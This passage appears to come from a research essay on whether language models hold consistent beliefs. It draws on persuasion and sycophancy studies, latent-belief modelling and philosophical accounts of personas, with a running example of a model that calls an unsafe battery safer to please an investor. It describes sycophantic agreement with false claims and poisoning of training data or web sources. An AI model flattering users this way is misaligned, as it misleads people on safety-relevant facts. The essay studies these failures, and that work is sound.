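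Some of these changes may be chance, however. Suppose a model favours one side of an issue 85% of the time, and nothing ever persuades it. The probability that two of its answers differ is

2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.255,

so it would appear to change sides on about a quarter of such issues. A model that favoured one side 72% of the time would appear to change on 40%, as many as Claude Sonnet 4 did in its actions after debate. The rates in the table are raw changes that make no allowance for this. But chance differences between two answers can't exceed 50% on average if the model's preferences stay fixed, so GPT-5's 72.7% must include real changes in what it says.

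The reading experiment gives better evidence that actions can change too. Grok 4's actions changed on 64.1% of items after it read Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind*, but on only 10.3% after it read Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex*. Its statements changed on 47.1% and 13.7%, respectively. Both measures depended heavily on the book, which random variation wouldn't explain. Gemini 2.5 Pro's actions changed on between 23% and 33% of items whichever of the fourteen texts it read, so much of that change may be noise. We don't know whether Grok 4's statements and actions changed on the same topics. The percentages are consistent with 51 topics for statements but only about 39 for actions, so some topics seem to have no action to compare.

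How closely each action is tied to the statement also matters. One dilemma is whether a city should let a street performance go ahead without all its permits. In the matching action question, the model has to decide this as a city official, which is almost the same question. In a tool task, the model refused entry to a traveller who lacked the required documents, and the judge counted this as support for stricter immigration controls. Someone who opposed stricter controls might well make the same decision under the existing rules.

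In conversations of two to ten rounds, models' statements changed early, while their actions kept changing as the persuasion continued. This could happen if a model first went along with a premise and only later relied on it. If the effect is real, a tester who checks the consequences too soon could conclude that a claim reaches only some of them when it is still spreading.

A model's answers to related questions can also change without being inferred from any particular claim. When Geng and colleagues masked the sentences most relevant to each topic, the shifts did not consistently shrink. Grok 4 changed its statements in 90% of cases when given conservative texts, whether or not the 200 most relevant sentences were masked. In *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026), text on other subjects made all five models more likely to accept false claims about wind energy that the text never mentioned.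 Acceptance of false claims rose by 14.22 percentage points more than acceptance of true ones. So if the investor's remark shifts an answer about Alder's casing, the model may be responding to the conversation as a whole rather than drawing an inference from the claim about fires.

### Consequences that remain untested

No published study seems to have tested several consequences of a claim that a model accepted from a user. The closest studies test at most one.

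Some studies test the opposite claim. *BrokenMath* (2025) gave models false mathematical statements to prove. To check whether a small Qwen model might sincerely believe them, it then asked the model to prove the opposite, and the model tried in 97.7% of cases. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed with two opposing stances when the prompt framed the user as a casual friend, but agreement fell to 5% under a neutral framing and 2% under an expert one. These results are good evidence that the models had no fixed opinion. They don't rule out a belief that lasts for one conversation, because the request to prove the opposite leaves out the user's false statement, and with it the cue that could have swayed the model.

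Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, describe a real case that resembles the nursery question. Paid services filled the web with articles promoting a smart wristband that didn't exist, and several AI assistants later recommended it. But the articles served as apparent evidence, so the case concerns misinformation more than sycophancy. A recommendation is also only one consequence of the false claim. In the researchers' experiment, some AI agents spread invented claims to others through messages and articles, and as many as 96.0% of the others came to accept them. The researchers measured spread by whether each agent said it accepted the claim, not by what else it went on to say or do.

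A model can also be swayed without changing its answer to a direct question. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, report that false training documents skewed models' decisions even when the models still answered the factual question correctly, and that later correction restored the models' factual accuracy but not their decisions. A sycophancy test that counts only changed answers would miss an effect like this.

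*BeliefScope* (2026) notes that sycophancy tests usually hold the evidence fixed while varying the pressure from the user. These tests can't show how much each contributed when a conversation contains both. For the Alder model, a tester would need to vary the investor's stake and the fire reports separately and record the effect on every consequence.

A tester could extend Shapira and colleagues' audience test with a few more questions. Suppose a user wrongly says that lead melts at a higher temperature than copper, and the model agrees. In separate copies of the conversation, the tester could ask which metal would stay solid in a furnace at 600°C, which would suit a pan for high heat, and what temperature each needs to melt. Half of the answers would go to the user and half to a private grader, and the tester would repeat each question with a request to set the user's suggestion aside. If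 the model still named lead for the furnace when only the grader would see the answer, even after that request, neither flattery nor an ordinary supposition would explain it well.

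## Whether one underlying belief explains the answers, and whose belief it is

If a model has one belief about something, an observer who infers that belief from a few answers should be able to predict the others. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder tested this on nine models, with 500 cases in each of three domains. The medical cases were patients who might have chronic kidney disease. The game cases came from Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. In the social science cases, the model had to predict which of two groups in an experiment would have the higher average result.

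Smolin and Wilder asked 16 questions about every case, each in its own prompt. Three asked how likely the event was, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Most of the decision questions came in matched versions. In one version, they told the model to screen if the chance of disease was at least 10%. In another, they told it that missing a sick patient was nine times as bad as screening a healthy one. In a third, they offered it a bet that gained nine points if the patient was sick and lost one point otherwise. Someone who weighs only the expected gains and losses would say yes to all three whenever the chance of disease is above 10%.

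### One hidden number for each case

Smolin and Wilder gave each case a hidden number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief that the event is true. For a yes/no decision j, they assumed that

log-odds of "yes" = α_j + β_j × log-odds of z, with β_j > 0.

The constants α_j and β_j depend only on the question, and z depends only on the case. For example, if α_j = 2.2 and β_j = 1, the model is evenly split when z is about 0.10. Making both constants four times as large keeps the switch at the same z but makes it much sharper. When a question asks for a probability, the model's answer should equal z on average.

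Because β_j is positive, a higher degree of belief must always make "yes" more likely, which limits the behaviour that the number can fit.

The researchers used most of the cases to find the constants that made the recorded answers most probable. On cases they had held back, they estimated z from the three likelihood answers to predict the 13 decisions, then estimated it from the decisions to predict the likelihood answers. For highly capable models, the predictions put 80–95% of pairs of cases in the right order (a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95), compared with 50% for guessing. They also accounted for 60–90% of the variance in the answers. Weaker models scored much lower, and when the decision was worded as a bet, they often answered yes only at a higher chance of disease. That effect largely disappeared in the strongest models.

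If a model used one body of information to judge how likely something was and another to decide what to do, two hidden numbers should predict its answers better than one. Smolin and Wilder added a second number for all nine models in all three domains, and the predictions were almost exactly as good as with one.

This is the best evidence so far that capable models have unified degrees of belief, at least on questions like these. It counts against a model having fragments that disagree about the cases, but it can't distinguish a single belief from two fragments that nearly always agree. It doesn't show that the model stores the belief in one place, because separate mechanisms, like those Anthropic reported for facts about bananas, could produce matching answers.

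The test favoured the models in some ways. Every prompt asked for written reasoning before the answer, so a strong model could estimate a probability in writing and then apply the rule it was given. The decisions were also choices between written options, and a model can act differently when it uses a tool. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, tested whether models' beliefs stayed consistent as a conversation grew longer, and found that making models larger was not enough to improve consistency. Further training on code and mathematics did improve it, but the same models made more logical errors.

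### Adding a cue to the test

No user in Smolin and Wilder's prompts hoped for a particular answer, so a model could do very well on their test and still recommend Alder to an investor while pricing Alder's insurance correctly.

Simply repeating the study with investors might miss the problem. Suppose that in neutral conversations the nursery question has α = 0 and β = 1, so a model whose degree of belief in "Alder is safer" is 0.2 recommends Alder 20% of the time. Suppose also that the investor's remark adds 2 to the log-odds of that recommendation, which raises the rate to 65%, but does not change the premium. If every conversation in the study contained the remark, the fitted α would be 2. One hidden number would then predict both answers as well as before, because α would include the bias.

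To avoid this, a tester should estimate the constants from neutral conversations and keep them fixed when adding the cue. With α still at 0, the nursery answers imply a z of 0.65 and the premiums imply 0.2, so no single value fits both.

The study would need several hundred pairs of products with different safety records, because estimating the constants requires z to vary. For each pair, the tester would ask questions in both the advice chat and the worksheet, with and without a remark about an investment. The tester could then check which of three descriptions best fits the answers given with the remark.

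| Description | What the cue changes | What its success would favour |
|---|---|---|
| One value of z for both settings | That value | A single degree of belief, or a supposition that the model uses everywhere |
| One value for advice and another for worksheets | Either value | Fragments, or an orderly kind of in-between belief |
| One value for both settings, plus a fixed push on questions worded like the claim | Only the push | A shallow output |

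As with a table of fragments, each description would have to predict the answers to held-out questions. The second description estimates two values, each from half as many answers, so its estimates are less precise. With only a few questions in each setting, it could predict less accurately than the first even if the model really were fragmented, so 16 questions per setting would be safer than 16 in total.

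### An encyclopedia with several authors

These tests treat the model as one believer. But the model gives opposite answers in the investor's conversation and the neutral one, even though both run on the same weights, and perhaps each conversation has its own believer. If so, the opposite answers are a disagreement between two believers rather than a contradiction within one.

An early version of this idea appears in *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022). Andreas imagined an encyclopedia written by three types of author: some believe a set of claims A, others believe a different set B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, even where the two contradict each other. He generated 10,000 articles, each a list of ten claims by a single author, and trained a small language model on them without labels showing who wrote each one.

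The trained model's articles contradicted one another, but most were internally consistent. About 31% fitted an A author, 33% fitted a B author, and 36% could only have come from an author who believed both sets. By the fifth word of an article, a simple classifier could identify the type of author from the model's internal activity 98% of the time. When Andreas set the model's starting state to the average for A articles, it wrote as an A author 89% of the time.

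Andreas concluded that the model as a whole had no beliefs about this small world, and that only the authors it imitated did. He therefore objected to looking for consistent beliefs in a whole model, which Hase and colleagues had done a year earlier.

In Andreas's encyclopedia, two articles can contradict each other because different authors wrote them, but an article that contradicts itself is the work of a single author with contradictory beliefs. The investor's conversation looks more like the article that contradicts itself.

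Today's chatbots also differ from Andreas's model, whose training favoured no author over another. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a model learns to simulate many characters during its first training, and later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Smolin and Wilder's results fit this account. They put each of their 16 questions in a separate prompt, so a capable model's degree of belief about a patient must stay much the same across conversations when the facts are the same.

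### The weights, the conversation or the persona

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out his reasons for rejecting other candidates. He rejects the model, as a set of weights, because it is an abstract object that doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently in different ones. He rejects the hardware because one conversation may move from a server in New York to one in Texas, and a single chip can handle many conversations at once. Chalmers settles on the thread, the series of computations that continue a conversation in turn, even if the company switches to a different model partway through.

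Chalmers uses the term "quasi-beliefs" to avoid claiming that models have real beliefs. A system quasi-believes a claim if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that a user can reverse these states at once by asking the model to play a villain, and doubts that a state so easily displaced deserves the name. The objection also applies to a claim that appears because a user mentions an investment. But it is weaker against quasi-beliefs in general, since Smolin and Wilder could use one number to predict answers even in domains they had not used for fitting.

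Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman also favour the single conversation over the whole model as the believer. On their view, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. Beckmann and Butlin explain that the believer should then be whatever we can predict with a simple and coherent set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. If there were no limit on dividing the system, a theorist could fit any behaviour by adding believers, just as Egan warned about adding belief states.

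Beckmann and Butlin agree that a conversation can have its own mind, and they support this with details of how models work. As a model processes text, it stores internal results for each word and uses them when it writes later words. When someone asked a Claude model for a line to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" became active before the model had begun the line, and guided what it wrote. These stored results, as well as the visible text, connect one part of a conversation with the next. If another model took over mid-line, it would have to process the text again and choose its own rhyme, perhaps "habit". Beckmann and Butlin would therefore count two minds in that case, where Chalmers counts one.

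They also think the beliefs may belong to personas. A persona, in their sense, is a stable profile of beliefs, values and traits that a model can return to, such as the helpful assistant or the "evil" character that emerges from training on a narrow set of bad material. In one version of this idea, a mind lasts as long as one persona is active in a conversation. In the other, the mind is the machinery in the model that produces the persona, so the same mind is present in every conversation where that persona appears.

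The second version allows one mind to believe a claim in one conversation and deny it in another. Beckmann and Butlin imagine two users giving the same persona credible but conflicting news. They compare this with a person who believes different things at different times because of different experiences. The comparison works less well for the Alder model, because owning shares in a company is not evidence about its batteries, so the assistant has no good reason to hold different beliefs in the two conversations.

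#### How much belief varies between copies

Smolin and Wilder tested whether belief belongs to the model or to a particular conversation. They took 30 cases from each domain and had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case five separate times. They then continued each piece of reasoning five times and asked for a probability. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from which piece of reasoning it started with.

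In a second experiment, they asked all 16 questions after each of 20 pieces of reasoning. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning helped predict answers that followed another, but usually not as well as other answers that followed the same piece. Copies of a model therefore share much of what they believe about a case, but each also reaches conclusions of its own.

This creates a problem for the Alder test, in which the tester asks each question in a separate copy of the conversation. Suppose half of the answers favour Alder. The model may have reasoned its way to Alder in half of the copies and to Birch in the other half, and in each copy it would have answered every question accordingly. The claim would then have spread fully in every copy where the model accepted it.

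Branching can show whether different copies of the model have formed different beliefs or the claim has spread only partway. The tester could let the model reason 100 times about which battery is safer, with the investor's remark in place, and then ask about both the nursery and the premium after each piece of reasoning. If 50 pieces lead to answers that favour Alder on both questions and the other 50 lead to answers that favour Birch on both, different copies have formed different beliefs. If all 100 lead to an Alder battery in the nursery and a higher premium for Alder, the claim has spread only partway every time. Half of the answers favour Alder in both cases, so the overall share can't distinguish them.

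### Several believers within one conversation

The choice of believer changes how we describe the Alder results, but it makes more difference between conversations than within one.

| The believer | Alder for the investor, Birch for another user | Alder for the nursery but the higher premium for Alder, both for the investor |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | One divided believer | One divided believer |
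| The conversation | Two believers who disagree | One divided believer |
| The persona, within one conversation | Two believers who disagree | One divided believer, unless the persona changes |
| The persona, across conversations | One divided believer | One divided believer, unless the persona changes |

"Divided" here could mean either fragmented or in between. A defender of the shallow-output view would say that the believer believes in Birch throughout and so is not divided.

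Someone who identifies the believer with the conversation could object that the tester's copies are separate conversations and so contain different believers. But the copies share everything up to the last question, including the remark and the model's statement that Alder is safer, so any difference between believers must come from that question. The tester can avoid the issue by asking for the nursery recommendation and the premium in a single message. If the model recommends Alder and also charges more to insure it, separate conversations can't be the explanation.

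One conversation can still involve more than one model. Some chat services send each message to either a quick model or a slower one that reasons at length, depending on what the user asks. The investor's request for advice might go to the quick model and the premium calculation to the slower one. On Beckmann and Butlin's view, the two models would be two minds, and the mismatch would be an ordinary disagreement between them. A tester has to make sure that the same model gave all the answers before concluding anything about divided belief.

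A change of persona is harder to rule out. Lampinen and colleagues found that probe scores swung when a model argued both sides, which could suggest two believers taking turns. But the scores also flipped when the researchers replayed a conversation that a different model had produced, and they take this as further evidence of role play. The scores for general science stayed steady, so any two believers would have to agree about nearly everything except the topic of the argument, which would make them look very much like two fragments of one believer's beliefs.

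Beckmann and Butlin themselves think most roles are too shallow to count as minds. They cite the historical characters, such as Darwin, that Sturgeon and colleagues studied. After light training, false claims that a character would have accepted scored 0.43 on the probe's scale, compared with 0.86 for true claims from the same era. If Darwin were a separate believer inside the model, we would expect the two scores to be much closer. A helpful assistant differs less between giving advice and working out a premium than it does from Darwin, so the two uses are hard to see as two personas.

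A tester with access to the model's internal activity could check whether it switches personas between answers. Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Lu and colleagues, who had three models play 275 roles and found a main direction in their activity along which the roles varied. Teachers and librarians are at one end, close to the ordinary assistant, and ghosts and demons are at the other. When a long conversation led a Qwen model to claim that it was conscious, its activity drifted away from the assistant's end. Beckmann and Butlin then edited the activity that the model had stored from its own earlier replies, moving it back towards the assistant. When they asked the model who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten before the edit and a "language model" ten times out of ten afterwards. If the Alder model's activity stays in the same place along this direction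 while it recommends a battery and while it prices the insurance, a switch between personas like these is unlikely to explain the answers.

Some people would divide the model further. Beckmann and Butlin report that the philosopher Jonathan Birch sees too little connection between one step of the computation and the next for any mind to last through a conversation. Congdon similarly suggests that if threads exist, they exist at the level of single words or parts of words. Different steps could then have different beliefs without any one believer being divided. But a believer that lasts for only one word would be gone before the second answer, so we could no longer ask whether its belief spreads to anything.

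For a model trained on Alder brochures, it matters more whether the belief belongs to the weights, the conversation or the persona, because the bias is in the weights and can appear with any user. Suppose the model recommends Alder to homeowners and Birch to fire officers. If each conversation has its own believer, the two groups have spoken to different believers, and neither need be inconsistent. But if the believer is the assistant persona across all its conversations, it has given contradictory advice.
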